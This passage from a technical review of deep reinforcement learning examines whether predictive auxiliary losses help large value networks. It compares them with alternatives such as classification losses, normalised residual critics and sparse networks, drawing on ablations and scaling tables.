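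On Humanoid, predictive features alone did not improve TD3. The standard agent scored 341 and the earlier version with OFENet scored 121, while the complete method scored 13,282.

Like the encoder in MR.Q, OFENet adds layers and parameters as well as a predictive loss. A better control would replace OFENet with a network of the same size trained on the value loss. Without that control, some of the benefit at each width could come from the extra layers or the larger input.

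### Removing the loss from deep critics

Two papers from August 2026 provide this kind of control, each at only one size. In *ProDVI*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) took an agent that adds next-observation prediction to TD3 and removed only the predictive loss. They also trained a TD3 enlarged to about as many parameters as the full agent, and normalised scores so that this TD3 scored 1.

On five Gym tasks, the agent scored 1.78 with the predictive loss and 1.55 without it, so extra parameters do not explain its whole advantage over TD3. The predictive loss accounts for 0.23 of the 0.78 gain over TD3, and the rest comes from other changes, such as better scaling of the observations. On seven difficult DeepMind Control tasks, removing the loss lowered the average return from 628 to 589.

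The benefit was less consistent in a version built on SAC. After a million steps on Gym, the agent scored 1.28 with the predictive loss and 1.10 without it. Halfway through training, however, it scored 0.94 with the loss and 0.98 without it, a difference well within the uncertainty.

ProDVI pretrains the encoder before the agent collects any experience. A language model writes a program that roughly imitates the physics of the task. The program generates 7 million artificial transitions, which the encoder learns to predict. The researchers then average the encoder's weights with new random ones, which they found works better than keeping the pretrained weights unchanged.

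The experiments combine this pretraining with the ordinary predictive loss in all four ways:

| When the encoder learns to predict | Gym score | DeepMind Control return |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.55 | 589 |
| Only before reinforcement learning | 1.76 | 620 |
| Only during reinforcement learning | 1.78 | 628 |
| Both | 1.85 | 646 |

Pretraining alone achieved most of the benefit of using a predictive loss throughout training. The JOWA study lacked a similar test, in which the network would learn to predict first and then train with TD learning alone. In these tasks, a predictive loss seems to help largely by giving the critic better features to start from, and it may not need to keep constraining those features during TD learning. The artificial physics was very inaccurate, so the encoder did not need correct knowledge of the environment to benefit from pretraining.

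The same may not hold for much larger networks or longer training. If TD learning gradually damages a large critic, good starting features might not protect it for long. Liu and colleagues did not vary the network's size or report its rank.

The same team's other paper, *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tests agents that learn from camera images. The team trained one critic to predict both its own future features and the next image. The average return across 28 tasks was 626, and it fell to 608 without feature prediction and to 615 without image prediction. These drops of 2% to 3% are small, but they probably understate what prediction contributes in total, because each version kept the other predictive loss.

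The researchers also divided each task's score by that of DrQ-v2, an older agent without predictive losses. On this scale, removing feature prediction lowered the average from 5.05 to 2.62. A few very hard tasks strongly influence this average. In one humanoid walking task, DrQ-v2 scored 2 out of 1,000 and the new agent scored 15. That counts as a large relative gain, even though neither agent could make the humanoid walk.

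How the predictive loss connected to the critic also mattered. The full agent has two small linear layers, called adapters, between the shared features and the feature-prediction loss. Without them, the average return was 597, lower than with no feature prediction. The researchers suggest that applying the loss directly to the shared features constrains them too much.

Latent self-prediction became well known on Atari through SPR and BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"). Both add it to a form of Q-learning and do not plan. BBF has a larger network than SPR but also differs in other ways, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of the predictive loss in a large network.

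Newer predictive agents do not clearly beat SPR when data are scarce. On Atari with 100,000 interactions per game, Liu and colleagues report an IQM human-normalised score of 0.43 for SPR, 0.40 for MR.Q and 0.42 for their own agent. The newer agents had higher mean scores (0.90 and 0.81, compared with 0.66 for SPR), so their advantage came from a minority of games.

### Which studies varied both size and prediction?

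Only the PPO and OFENet experiments compared agents with and without the predictive component at more than one network size. In both, the component helped at every size tested, but neither set of results includes how much the benefit grew with size.

| Agent and study | Size range | Loss removed at more than one size? | Planning? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (Obando-Ceron and colleagues) | Four sizes | Yes | No | Predictive version better at every size |
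| MR.Q (Obando-Ceron and colleagues) | Several sizes | No | No | Scores rose smoothly with size |
| Newt (Obando-Ceron and colleagues) | Several sizes | No | Yes | Smaller gains from size than MR.Q |
| MR.Q (Fujimoto and colleagues) | One size | No, one size only | No | Removal lowered scores on all four benchmarks |
| TD-MPC (Hansen and colleagues) | Enlarged from about 1M parameters | No | Yes | Larger models often did worse |
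| TD-MPC2 (Hansen and colleagues) | 1M to 317M parameters | No | Yes | Score rose from 16.0 to 70.6 |
| SAC with OFENet (Ota and colleagues) | 256 to 2,048 units | Yes, along with OFENet's layers | No | Higher return and srank at all three widths |
| TD3 with observation prediction (Liu and colleagues) | One size | No, one size only | No | Removal lowered the Gym score from 1.78 to 1.55 |
| Image-based agent with two predictive losses (Liu and colleagues) | One size | No, one size only | No | Removing either loss lowered the average return by 2% to 3% |

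## When does a predictive loss fail to help, or do harm?

A predictive loss does not reliably improve a value network. TD-MPC often got worse as it grew despite having such a loss, and in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* latent self-prediction had the least consistent effect of any part of the agent. A predictive loss can fill the features with irrelevant detail, outweigh the other losses, or produce features that are poor for estimating value. Even when it raises the score, it may do so through a simpler effect, such as smaller updates to the backbone, rather than by stabilising TD learning.

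### Irrelevant detail

An observation-prediction loss includes the error on every part of the observation, whether or not that part affects the reward. On an 84 × 84 screen, a bullet that covers four pixels accounts for 4 of the 7,056 terms in the loss, while a moving background may account for thousands. A network with limited capacity can therefore lower its loss more by modelling the background, even if only the bullet can end the game.

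Latent self-prediction lets the features omit the background, so it should cope better. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding latent self-prediction and observation prediction separately to DQN on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 30 seeds per setting. On the ordinary games, neither loss made DQN worse and both often helped. Latent self-prediction did better than observation prediction in three of the five.

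The researchers then added distractions. In one test they attached random noise to each observation. In another they attached two copies of the game Freeway, which were played with random actions and had no effect on the reward. With random noise, latent self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. With the Freeway copies, no method had a clear advantage, and in several cases the agents learned nothing.

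One likely reason is that nothing can predict random noise, so representing it does not lower a predictive loss. By contrast, the cars in Freeway follow rules, so features that track them are easy to predict. Latent self-prediction is therefore only a partial remedy. But the Freeway copies also hampered DQN without a predictive loss, so prediction was not the only problem.

Another test scrambled the observations by multiplying them by a random binary matrix. Voelcker and colleagues' theory for linear networks implies that scrambling should not change what latent self-prediction can learn, but scrambling lowered every agent's performance. Plain DQN's performance fell most, and latent self-prediction recovered more of the original performance than the other methods in two games. The researchers attribute part of the damage to DQN's convolutional layer, which is designed for images in which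 neighbouring pixels are related.

If predictive losses do harm by using up capacity, they should harm small networks most. Voelcker and colleagues did not vary network size, but *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* found that predictive losses improved and stabilised learning particularly in networks with limited resources. This result is hard to reconcile with either the capacity explanation or the idea that large networks benefit most from prediction.

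### One loss swamping another

A predictive loss can also dominate training simply because its numbers are bigger. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HarmonyDream*, studied this in DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model from images and trains its actor and critic on trajectories imagined with that model. The world model minimises

L = w_o L_observation + w_r L_reward + w_d L_dynamics

where L_dynamics measures how well the model predicts its own next features. By default, all three weights are about 1. The observation loss adds up errors over 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, while the reward loss covers only one, and it was about 100 times smaller. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, raising w_r to 10 or 100 made the agent learn much faster. Removing the observation loss altogether gave worse and highly variable results, so the agent needed both.

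HarmonyDream sets the weights automatically. For each loss L_i, it also trains a positive number σ_i, by minimising

L_i / σ_i + log(1 + σ_i)

Each loss is multiplied by a weight of 1/σ_i. Increasing σ_i reduces this first term but increases the second, log(1 + σ_i). If the second term were log σ_i, the best σ_i would equal the average loss, and every weighted loss would average 1. A reward loss of 0.01 would then get a weight of 100, which could make training unstable. Adding 1 inside the logarithm reduces that weight to about 9.5. With this change, an observation loss of 100 and a reward loss of 1 become 0.99 and 0.62 after weighting, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to 1.6.

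This worked well on tasks with small but important objects. The agent succeeded in over 75% of attempts at Push and over 90% at Assembly, two robot-arm tasks on which the original DreamerV2 failed to learn anything useful. On benchmarks with plain backgrounds and prominent objects, the method made little difference but did no harm. These experiments show that a badly weighted predictive loss can make prediction look less useful than it is. They do not balance a predictive loss against a TD loss, because Dreamer's critic learns separately from the world model.

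The same imbalance can arise within a single observation. Suppose one sensor reading varies by about 100 and another by about 0.1. An error of 10% of the range adds 10² = 100 to the loss for the first reading and 0.01² = 0.0001 for the second, a million times less. In *NASDAQ*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they paired TD3 with OFENet, the separate feature network that Ota and colleagues had used with SAC, and trained it on six simulated-robot tasks. OFENet's predictive loss ended below 0.2 on four tasks but reached 139 on Humanoid and 272 on a task with a running dog. A few readings with large ranges caused most of the error on those two tasks. OFENet also scored below MR.Q on both, with 6,063 against 7,207 on Humanoid and 66 against 300 on the dog task.

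Their remedy, SARON, normalises each reading before the network receives or predicts it:

õ = (o − m) / s, limited to between −10 and 10

Here m and s are the reading's mean and standard deviation, averaged mainly over recent episodes so they follow the agent's changing behaviour. SARON leaves out episodes with unusually low returns, which probably come from exploration. The NASDAQ agent combines this normalisation with a TD3-style critic that also predicts the next normalised observation.

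| Agent | Gym score | DeepMind Control return |
|---|---|---|
| OFENet with TD3 | 1.48 | 567 |
| OFENet with TD3 and SARON | 1.64 | 587 |
| NASDAQ without normalisation or prediction | 1.29 | 593 |
| NASDAQ with SARON but no prediction | 1.55 | 744 |
| NASDAQ with SARON and observation prediction | 1.79 | 805 |

The Gym scores are relative to an enlarged TD3, which scores 1, and all results come from five seeds. Normalisation without a predictive loss produced about half of NASDAQ's gain on Gym and 70% of it on DeepMind Control. A simpler normalisation, using averages over all past data, did slightly better than SARON on Gym (1.63) and slightly worse on DeepMind Control (713). Much of the improvement therefore comes from giving the value network better-scaled inputs.

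Prediction still added 0.24 on Gym and 61 points on DeepMind Control. The comparison doesn't include NASDAQ with prediction but without normalisation, so it doesn't show how much normalisation makes prediction more useful. Adding SARON to OFENet raised its DeepMind Control return by only 20 points, leaving it far below MR.Q's 791, so unequal errors are unlikely to be OFENet's main weakness on that benchmark.

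Even with normalisation, the predictive loss as a whole still needs a weight. Liu and colleagues compare the size of its gradient in the shared layers with that of the value loss, and choose a weight that keeps the ratio mostly between 0.1 and 2 on a few tasks. The weights were 10 for Gym, 2 for DeepMind Control with state readings, 1 for Atari and 0.1 for DeepMind Control with camera images, so a weight that suits one benchmark can be a hundred times too large for another. Each weight stays fixed during training, although the gradients change.

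### Conflicting gradients between tasks

Two losses of similar size can still interfere if they push the shared weights in different directions. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of their gradients:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

Suppose the gradients for two tasks are (3, 1) and (−2, 1). Their cosine similarity is about −0.71, and their sum is (1, 2). A small step against this sum lowers the first task's loss but leaves the second task's loss almost unchanged, because (1, 2) · (−2, 1) = 0.

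*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) examined such conflicts in UniZero, a transformer that jointly learns to predict values, actions, rewards and its own next features, and plans with these predictions. When one UniZero model trained on eight Atari games, it learned easy games such as Pong, but its performance on Seaquest and Chopper Command collapsed late in training. At the same time, the share of dormant neurons rose sharply, the features grew in magnitude and their effective rank fell. UniZero's predictive losses therefore did not prevent the problems that researchers hope such losses will prevent.

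The ScaleZero paper compared several remedies. Telling the network which game it was playing helped early on but had little lasting benefit. SimNorm, which TD-MPC2 uses to bound features, prevented the collapse but seemed to restrict what the features could represent. Reweighting the gradients of different games helped inconsistently and took a lot of computation. A mixture of experts worked best and became the basis of the ScaleZero agent.

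In the version they used to measure conflict, each of the four transformer blocks has one shared expert that processes every input and eight others that a learned rule selects from. If two games use different experts, neither game's gradient changes the other's expert. The researchers measured conflict as the most negative cosine similarity between any two games' gradients. Conflict was lower in the expert layers and at their inputs than in the ordinary transformer, but about the same at the encoder's output. Within the expert layers, most of the remaining conflict was in the shared expert.

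Their theory suggests that the experts have to specialise before they can help much. If K tasks each choose one of M experts at random, the expected conflict is at most about

G × [1 − M! / ((M − K)! Mᴷ)]

where G is the largest conflict on any single expert. The part in brackets is the probability that at least two tasks share an expert. It is 12.5% for two tasks and eight experts, but 99.8% for eight tasks and eight experts. In the experiment, each game's choice of experts did become more concentrated during training.

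ScaleZero kept dormancy near zero and avoided the collapse on the hard games. Its scores were close to those of separate UniZero models trained on one task each:

| Benchmark | Average | Separate models | One ScaleZero model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games (human = 1) | Mean | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 26 Atari games (human = 1) | Median | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 18 DeepMind Control tasks | Mean | 787.2 | 769.7 |
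| 18 DeepMind Control tasks | Median | 875.1 | 887.3 |

One model could therefore replace many with little loss in average performance, though the lower Atari median suggests that some games still suffered.

These measurements do not show that prediction caused the conflict, because they compare the total gradients of different games, and each total includes value, action, reward and feature losses. Testing whether prediction conflicts with TD learning would require comparing their gradients within a single game. Experts also improved Rainbow when it trained on one game at a time without a predictive loss, so reducing conflict between tasks may not be the only benefit of experts.

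### Features that predict well but hide value

Features can predict the environment very well and still be the same for states with different values. For example, suppose a room has a light that is red or green and a door that is open or shut. At each step, the light keeps its colour with probability 0.95, and the door independently stays as it is with probability 0.6. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step that begins with the door open. With γ = 0.9, the value is 5.61 if the door is open and 4.39 if it is shut, whatever the colour of the light.

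Suppose a linear network has two features. One is constant, and the other can record either the light or the door. The network predicts the probabilities of the four possible next states. Summed over the four current states, its squared error in these probabilities is 0.07 if it records the light and 0.84 if it records the door. The predictive loss favours the light because its colour lasts longer than the door's position. But if the network records only the light, "red light, door open" and "red light, door shut" have identical features. A value head must give them the same value, and its best estimate is 5 for both.

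Voelcker and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the patterns in a distraction last longer than those that determine the reward, the best features for prediction may describe only the distraction. Those features can represent the average reward but not how it varies.

Training the backbone with the TD loss as well can restore the missing information. In the example, the constant feature could become proportional to the value while the other still records the light. The values would then be exact, and the prediction error would rise only from 0.072 to 0.086, but observation prediction would still pull the features slightly away from this solution. Latent self-prediction can be more compatible with exact values. If a feature is 1 for an open door and −1 for a shut one, its expected next value is always 0.2 times its current value, so a linear predictor already predicts it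 as well as possible. Voelcker and colleagues prove that the combined loss can have this kind of solution, but not that training reaches it.

Their experiments partly support this. When they blocked the TD gradients and trained the backbone only on prediction, latent self-prediction learned no useful features in several games, while observation prediction did much better. Latent self-prediction therefore seems to need TD learning to keep relevant information in the features. TD gradients usually helped, but in Seaquest, the game with the rarest rewards, observation prediction worked much better without them and matched latent self-prediction combined with TD learning.

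Another remedy is to give reward prediction more weight. Ma and colleagues trained DreamerV2 offline on a task in which a robot arm must lift a lever. With the default weights, the model predicted that the lever moved with the arm even when the arm had failed to lift it, and it predicted the wrong rewards. Multiplying the weight of the reward loss by 100 corrected this, and the features also encoded the positions of the important objects more accurately.

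Predicting rewards can also reduce performance. When Liu and colleagues trained NASDAQ to predict the total reward over the next few steps as well as the next observation, its DeepMind Control return rose from 589 to 606 with camera images but fell from 805 to 762 with state readings. They suggest that short-term rewards are a less noisy signal than bootstrapped values, which matters more with images, but that they bias the features towards the near future.

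### Controls for a regularising effect

When a predictive loss raises the score without planning, there are at least three possible explanations. It may regularise the backbone, constraining it so that TD learning doesn't damage it. It may produce better features, which would help even if TD learning were perfectly stable. Or it may lower the effective learning rate of the TD loss, so that each TD error changes the backbone less.

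The learning-rate effect can arise because Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. Suppose the predictive gradient for a weight is typically ρ times as large as the TD gradient, and the two vary independently around zero. Their combined typical size is √(1 + ρ²) times that of the TD gradient alone, so the TD part of each update shrinks to

1 / √(1 + ρ²)

of its former size. With ρ = 0.1 it keeps 99.5% of its size, and with ρ = 2 it keeps only 45%. These are the ends of the range that Liu and colleagues aimed for in NASDAQ, which uses a version of Adam, so the effect could be anywhere from negligible to large.

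Several controls could separate the explanations:

| Control, used in place of the joint predictive loss | If it matches the predictive agent |
|---|---|
| A lower learning rate for the backbone | Smaller TD updates are enough |
| A penalty on the backbone's weights, matched to the predictive agent | General restraint is enough |
| An auxiliary loss with fixed random targets | The network doesn't need to learn how the environment changes |
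| A backbone trained on prediction and then frozen | Better features are enough |

The learning-rate control has to change the learning rate itself. Multiplying the TD loss by 0.45 would have almost no effect with Adam, because Adam divides the gradients by a running estimate of their size, which would shrink by the same factor. The value head should keep its original learning rate, since the predictive gradient never reaches it.

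Researchers could adjust the strength of the weight penalty until the weights grow at the same rate as in the predictive agent. If the agent with the penalty scored poorly, regularisation could still explain the predictive loss's effect, because that loss may restrain particular features without limiting the overall size of the weights. A penalty on changes in the features would test that possibility more directly.

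Random targets could come from a second network with fixed random weights. If that network receives the current observation, its outputs provide many fixed labels but no information about what happens next. If it receives the next observation, the main network has to learn something about how the environment changes in order to predict the outputs. Comparing the two would show whether this information matters.

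Some evidence suggests that predictions need not be meaningful to help. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method from *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021) that predicts random features of observations for random actions. The method improved the network's features even when gradients from the main task were blocked. But its targets still depend on the effects of actions, so they are closer to the version that uses the next observation.

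A test with a frozen backbone is informative mainly if it succeeds. If it fails, the features may lack information about value, as in the example with the light and the door. Voelcker and colleagues ran a similar control by blocking TD gradients, though their backbone kept learning from new observations. A useful follow-up is to switch prediction off after pretraining and let TD learning change the backbone. In ProDVI, this kept most of the benefit, which favours better features as the explanation there.

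Agents that learn online also collect different data, so an agent with a better policy may gather better training examples and widen a small initial difference. Running the controls on the same fixed dataset would remove this effect, though the results might not carry over to online learning. Researchers would also need to run each control at several network sizes to explain gains in large networks. If the default learning rate is too high for large networks, a predictive loss could help them more than small networks just by shrinking their TD updates.

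## Can large value networks be trained stably without a world model?

Large value networks can be trained stably without a world model, at least on simulated robots and some sets of Atari games. Researchers have trained critics of up to a billion parameters with TD learning and no predictive loss, and the larger critics did better. Most of the successful methods change the TD loss, normalise the signals inside the critic, or both. TQL's entropy control, mixtures of experts and multi-skip connections also work without a world model.

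### Classification with HL-Gauss

The usual squared TD loss is a form of regression. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, replaced it with classification, in which the network outputs probabilities for a set of possible returns, as JOWA's does. Their most successful version, HL-Gauss, comes from earlier work on supervised learning. It works as follows:

1. Divide the range of possible returns into bins of equal width ς, and call the centre of each bin z_i.
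2. Compute the ordinary TD target, y = r + γ Q̄(s′, a′).
3. Centre a normal distribution with standard deviation σ on y. The share of the distribution that falls inside a bin is that bin's target probability, p_i.
4. Let the Q-value head output one score per bin, and turn the scores into probabilities p̂_i with a softmax.
5. Minimise the cross-entropy, − Σ p_i log p̂_i.

The Q-value is again the average return, Σ p̂_i z_i. If F is the cumulative normal distribution, the target probabilities are

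p_i = F((z_i + ς/2 − y)/σ) − F((z_i − ς/2 − y)/σ)

The first section's worked example had a target of 6.94. With bins of width 1 centred on whole numbers and the study's usual setting of σ = 0.75ς, the target becomes:

| Bin centre | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 2.7% | 25.1% | 49.4% | 20.9% | 1.8% |

The average is again 6.94. A simpler method, two-hot, gets the same average by putting 94% on 7 and 6% on 6. But the two-hot loss is the same whether the network puts the rest of its probability, beyond what it gives 6 and 7, on 8 or on 12, while the HL-Gauss loss is lower if it goes on 8.

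Classification also limits the size of the gradient a bad target can produce. With squared error, the gradient at the output is 2(Q − y), so a target that is wrong by 1,000 produces a gradient a thousand times as large as one that is wrong by 1. With cross-entropy, the gradient for each bin's score is p̂_i − p_i, which lies between −1 and 1. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Farebrother and colleagues also used squared error to train a network with the same softmax output, which again kept the Q-values within a fixed range, and it did no better than an ordinary network.

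### Scaling results for HL-Gauss

| Task | Networks | With squared error | With HL-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Atari games, one at a time | Soft MoE with 1 to 8 experts | Improves with more experts | About 30% higher at every size |
| 63 variants of Asteroids, learned together online | 2M to 44M parameters | Gets much worse in large networks | Improves slightly in large networks |
| 40 Atari games, learned together offline | Up to 80M parameters | Levels off | Keeps improving |

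The Asteroids result is the best evidence that the loss affects scaling. Changing only the critic's loss, with five seeds per setting, turned a decline with size into a small gain. In the mixture-of-experts test, HL-Gauss raised scores by the same factor at every size, so it improved the agent without making extra parameters more useful.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested HL-Gauss on transformers. It raised the peak success rate of a 60-million-parameter network controlling a simulated robot arm by 67%, and it improved a 125-million-parameter network that played Wordle. A 270-million-parameter chess network also improved, but it learned from a chess engine's fixed evaluations, without bootstrapping, so that result provides little evidence about TD learning.

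Several tests suggest that classification helps a network learn from noisy or changing targets. In offline training on 17 Atari games, agents with squared error got worse as training continued, while those with HL-Gauss remained stable. In a supervised test where the targets for a set of images were repeatedly raised, networks trained by classification kept more of their ability to fit the new targets. A new linear Q-value head fitted to the frozen features of trained Atari agents also performed best with HL-Gauss features.

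Most of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error disappeared with offline SARSA, which bootstraps from recorded actions. Offline SARSA also kept feature co-adaptation low in *DR3*. Both results suggest that targets built from actions the agent chooses itself are a main source of trouble. HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well on Atari without sticky actions, where the games are deterministic.

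### Normalised residual critics

Other researchers stabilised TD learning by redesigning the critic. Their networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input:

x ← x + MLP(LayerNorm(x))

Here, MLP is a small network of two ordinary layers. The direct path from input to output keeps the gradient from shrinking towards zero. If each block's correction multiplies the gradient by 0.1, ten blocks without the direct path would shrink it to a ten-billionth of its size. The direct path adds 1 to each block's factor, making it 1.1, so the gradient would instead grow to about 2.6 times its size over ten blocks.

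Normalisation can also remove the cause of divergence in the two-state example from the first section. There the features were 1 and 2, and the TD error grew 8% a step when training updated only the first state. One of these designs, SimbaV2, appends a constant of 3 to its normalised input and then rescales the result to length 1. Applied to the example, this gives features of about (0.32, 0.95) and (0.55, 0.83), whose dot product is 0.965. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update now multiplies the error by

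1 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.965 − 1) ≈ 0.987

so the error shrinks by 1.3% a step. More generally, the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is never more than 1, so such features can never meet the condition for non-convergence in *DR3*. That condition covers only linear models, and avoiding it doesn't guarantee convergence.

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, built BRO, a version of SAC with layer normalisation after every layer of the critic. BRO also uses weight decay, periodic resets of the whole network and a more optimistic way of exploring. They compared its critic with two others on difficult tasks with a simulated dog, keeping the rest of BRO the same:

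| Critic | Final return | Average Q-value | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's critic | 763.5 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Residual network with spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain network | 167 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |

The highest possible return on these tasks is 1,000, so the plain critic's values were impossibly high. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input, kept the average value moderate but left a huge TD error.

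BRO's performance improved as its critic grew from 0.55 million to around 5 million parameters, then levelled off in tests that went up to 26 million. A 26-million-parameter critic updated once per step also outperformed a small critic updated 15 times per step, in a third of the time. But the architecture was not enough by itself, because the same critic performed poorly in standard SAC.

*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) needed fewer additions than BRO. It combined residual blocks with layer normalisation, rescaled each observation using running averages, and used this network in SAC without changing the algorithm. On three humanoid tasks, enlarging the actor and critic from 0.1 to 17 million parameters lowered the returns of plain networks but raised SimBa's. Without resets, SimBa still improved with more updates per step, while BRO learned almost nothing in the same test.

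Lee and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, a tendency to learn smooth functions. They measured how smooth each architecture's outputs were before training and found that smoother architectures scaled better. They compared only a handful of architectures, so the correlation could have another cause. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also found limits to SimBa's gains from size when they tested it with its default optimiser.

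SimBa does not constrain the size of its weights, so its effective learning rate drifts during training. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SimbaV2, which rescales the weight vectors to length 1 after every update. SimbaV2 also normalises the features to length 1, scales the rewards and trains the critic by classification.

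As the critics were widened from 0.3 to 17.8 million parameters, SimbaV2 kept improving on five hard HumanoidBench tasks, but SimBa levelled off. Both improved on the hardest DeepMind Control tasks. The next table compares them with two predictive agents at replay ratios of 2 or less.

| Agent | Predictive loss? | Hard DeepMind Control tasks | All 57 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Yes, with planning | 0.465 | 0.749 |
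| MR.Q | Yes | 0.723 | Not reported |
| BRO | No | 0.693 | 0.731 |
| SimBa | No | 0.706 | 0.780 |
| SimbaV2 | No | 0.729 | 0.892 |

SimbaV2 and MR.Q scored about the same on the hard tasks, with an uncertainty of about 0.06 each. Good performance on these benchmarks therefore does not require a predictive loss.

Some components of SimbaV2 contributed more than others. Replacing the classification loss with squared error lowered the overall score from 0.892 to 0.846, a drop that could be due to chance. Without normalising the input to length 1, the score was 0.809. A version that kept the classification loss and reward scaling but used no length-1 normalisation did not benefit from higher replay ratios.

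### TD-overfitting in small critics

With critics like these, larger networks can make TD learning more stable, contrary to the usual claim. Fu and colleagues trained BRO and SimbaV2 critics of different widths. They measured training TD error on the replay buffer and validation TD error on transitions that the same agent collected in a separate copy of the environment and never trained on.

On h1-crawl, in which a simulated humanoid has to crawl, wider critics had lower training and validation errors. Larger batches lowered every critic's training error but raised the validation error of critics with 256 or 512 units. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting. Wider critics could use much larger batches before this happened. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a large network fits the noise in its training data, so its training error falls while its validation error rises.

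One explanation is that a small critic has to use the same features for many situations, so fitting one batch of targets also changes its value estimates for other situations, including those used to compute the next targets. A large batch pushes the critic consistently towards poor targets, whereas the noisier updates from small batches partly cancel out. A larger critic can change one value with less effect on the others.

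To test whether the targets were the cause, the researchers trained a second, passive critic alongside the main one. The passive critic learned to match the main critic's targets, but it produced no targets and did not influence the agent's actions. This let the researchers vary the size of the network that made the targets separately from the size of the network that fitted them.

The quality of the targets mattered more than the passive critic's capacity to fit them. When the main critic was small, the passive critic had a high validation error whatever its own width. A passive critic with 2,048 units fitted the targets of a 512-unit main critic only slightly better than a smaller passive critic did. When the main critic had 2,048 units, passive critics with 512 or 1,024 units fitted its targets quite well.

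This test has two limits. The passive critic's error measures how well the targets generalise to new transitions, not whether they are correct. The main critic also influences which data the agent collects, so a larger critic may have produced easier data as well as better targets.

Fu and colleagues turned the results into a rule for the largest useful batch size:

B = a / [ρ^α (1 + b N^(−β))]

where ρ is the replay ratio, N is the number of parameters, and a, b, α and β are positive constants fitted to each task. For h1-crawl at one update per step, the rule gives a batch of about 135 for a million parameters and 900 for ten million. At eight updates per step, the figures fall to about 72 and 480. The rule's predictions were off by 49% on average, but this matters little because a wide range of batch sizes worked well.

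The learning rate needed less adjustment. The best value fell somewhat as critics grew, but the default remained close to the best at every size. To reach the same performance at a fixed compute budget, enlarging only the critic took 11% more data than increasing critic size and replay ratio together, and raising only the replay ratio took 26% more.

These results apply to regularised critics on simulated robots. The study did not include plain networks, and it tested SimbaV2 on only two tasks and critics with 4,096 units on only three. Larger critics were not always better, since those with 2,048 units did worse than those with 1,024 on humanoid-stand at low replay ratios.

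### Large critics for many tasks

*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) showed that offline TD learning could also benefit from large networks. It trained one convolutional network to play 40 Atari games from recorded data. Its method, Scaled Q-learning, combines normalised features with C51, a distributional loss of the kind JOWA uses.

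Farebrother and colleagues later kept this design and changed only the loss. With squared error, performance stopped improving beyond the smallest of three networks. C51 did better, and HL-Gauss did best. The largest HL-Gauss network, with 80 million parameters, scored about 45% above the best earlier result. These results provide a comparison across sizes that the JOWA study lacks, since it included Scaled Q-learning at only one size. An offline value network can evidently improve with size without a world-model loss, although these networks were convolutional and JOWA is a transformer.

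Online critics have grown much larger. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) combined BRO's critic with a classification loss and a learned vector that identifies each task, and tested the resulting agent, BRC, on 283 tasks, including 26 Atari games. The earlier BRO study had also tried classification losses, HL-Gauss and C51, but many of its runs became unstable and never finished. BRC divides each task's rewards by the highest return the agent has achieved so far, which keeps the values within the range of the classification bins and may explain why classification now worked.

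On nine humanoid tasks, plain critics got worse as they grew, even when one network learned all nine tasks from more varied data. BRO's critic improved with size, and improved more when trained by classification. Gains levelled off at about 64 million parameters when each network learned one task, but continued beyond 250 million when one network learned all nine. Much of the benefit of very large critics may come from being able to learn more tasks. Gradients from different tasks also conflicted less in larger critics.

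The researchers tested every combination of the larger critic, the classification loss and the task vectors to find out which change mattered most. They averaged each change's contribution over all the orders in which the three could be added. The larger critic accounted for about 60% of the improvement. This figure includes the benefit of BRO's normalised design, so it doesn't mean that size alone would have helped.

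BRC's billion-parameter critic learned a set of 80 robot tasks online. It matched TD-MPC2's final score with about a hundredth as much data. But TD-MPC2 had learned offline, while BRC could choose its own actions and learn from the results, so the comparison is better evidence about online learning than about world models. When Nauman and colleagues trained BRC offline, it scored slightly below TD-MPC2. They suggest that Q-learning from fixed data may be harder than learning a model of the environment. Planning may also have contributed to TD-MPC2's lead.

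### Sparse networks

Removing connections can also make a large critic easier to train. In their 2025 study of network sparsity, Ma, Li and colleagues deleted a randomly chosen subset of the weights before training and never restored them. If a layer connects 1,000 units to another 1,000, deleting 80% of the connections leaves 200,000 of the million weights, so each receiving unit has about 200 inputs. The layer keeps its width, but a change to one unit affects fewer others.

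Sparse SimBa networks kept improving with size past the point where dense ones stopped. They also resisted plasticity loss better and had less interference between gradients. Their connections were deleted at random, so the benefit can't have come from identifying useless neurons, as ReDo does. The result suggests that the number of connections, and not just width, causes some of the trouble in large critics.

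### Comparison with predictive losses

| Remedy | Largest network | What it adds | Compared at several sizes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HL-Gauss | 125M | A larger output layer and a range for the returns | Yes |
| BRO, SimBa and SimbaV2 | 26M | Normalisation and residual connections | Yes |
| BRC | 1B | Both of the above, plus task vectors | Yes |
| Predictive losses | 317M (TD-MPC2, with planning) | Prediction heads, often an encoder, and loss weights | Only with PPO and OFENet |

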